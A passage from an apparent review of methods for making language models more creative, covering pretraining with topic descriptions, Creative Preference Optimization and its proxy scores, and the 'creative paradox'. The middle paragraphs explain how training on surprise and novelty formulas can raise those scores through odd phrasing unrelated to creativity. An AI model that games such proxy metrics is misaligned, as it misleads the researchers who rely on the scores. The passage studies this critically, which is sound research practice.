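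Springer and colleagues tried to prevent the loss. During pretraining, they put a short description of each document's topic and content before the text. During SFT, the model learned to write answers that fit such descriptions, but training did not adjust how it chose the descriptions. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity that ordinary SFT had left. The result suggests that SFT narrows the choice of what to write about, and that a model can learn to write good answers without this narrowing. The method requires changes to pretraining, so it cannot help an existing model.

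### Training on the test

*Creative Preference Optimization* builds creativity scores directly into preference tuning. Its data comes from people's answers to creativity tests, paired so that the preferred answer is the one raters found more creative. The loss for each pair is the ordinary DPO loss multiplied by

λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality

where the four scores describe the preferred answer and each λ sets a weight. Pairs with a high-scoring preferred answer then have more influence on the model.

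The resulting models beat GPT-4o and the tuned models they started from on diversity, novelty and surprise, but the study measured these with the same formulas it had used in training. These scores are only proxies for creativity. They may track it well in ordinary text, where nobody is trying to raise them, but training rewards anything that raises them, including changes that have nothing to do with creativity. Surprise, for example, is how improbable the text is according to another language model, so odd phrasing raises the score. Novelty is how far the average distance between a text's words differs from the norm in either direction, so a text whose words are unusually alike can score as well as one whose words are unusually varied.

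Activation steering, whose vector came from DAT lists, is an example of this risk. Someone who tested it on the DAT but not the AUT would have reported a large gain in creativity.

The test therefore has to differ from the training target, preferably by using human judges who do not know which model wrote what. *Creative Preference Optimization* includes 320 comparisons by such judges, who generally found its models' answers more creative. But the comparisons cover one task and four prompts, with about 16 for each of 20 pairings of models. The models also gave more distinct answers on NoveltyBench than any others on its leaderboard at the time. Sahu and colleagues tested one version on stories. Its embedding distance was 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the model it started from, but its stories were less relevant. The outside evidence points to a smaller gain than the study's own scores do.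 None of these comparisons included a true base model, because the models the paper calls "base" had already been through post-training.

Training a model to be original has a further problem, which Albalak and colleagues call the creative paradox. Rewarding a model for an original answer makes it give that answer more often. If raters loved the idea of grinding a brick into pigment, a model trained on their scores might suggest it to everyone. The idea would still get full marks on a rarity score based on people's answers from before the training, so researchers need to recalculate rarity using new answers from both people and the model.
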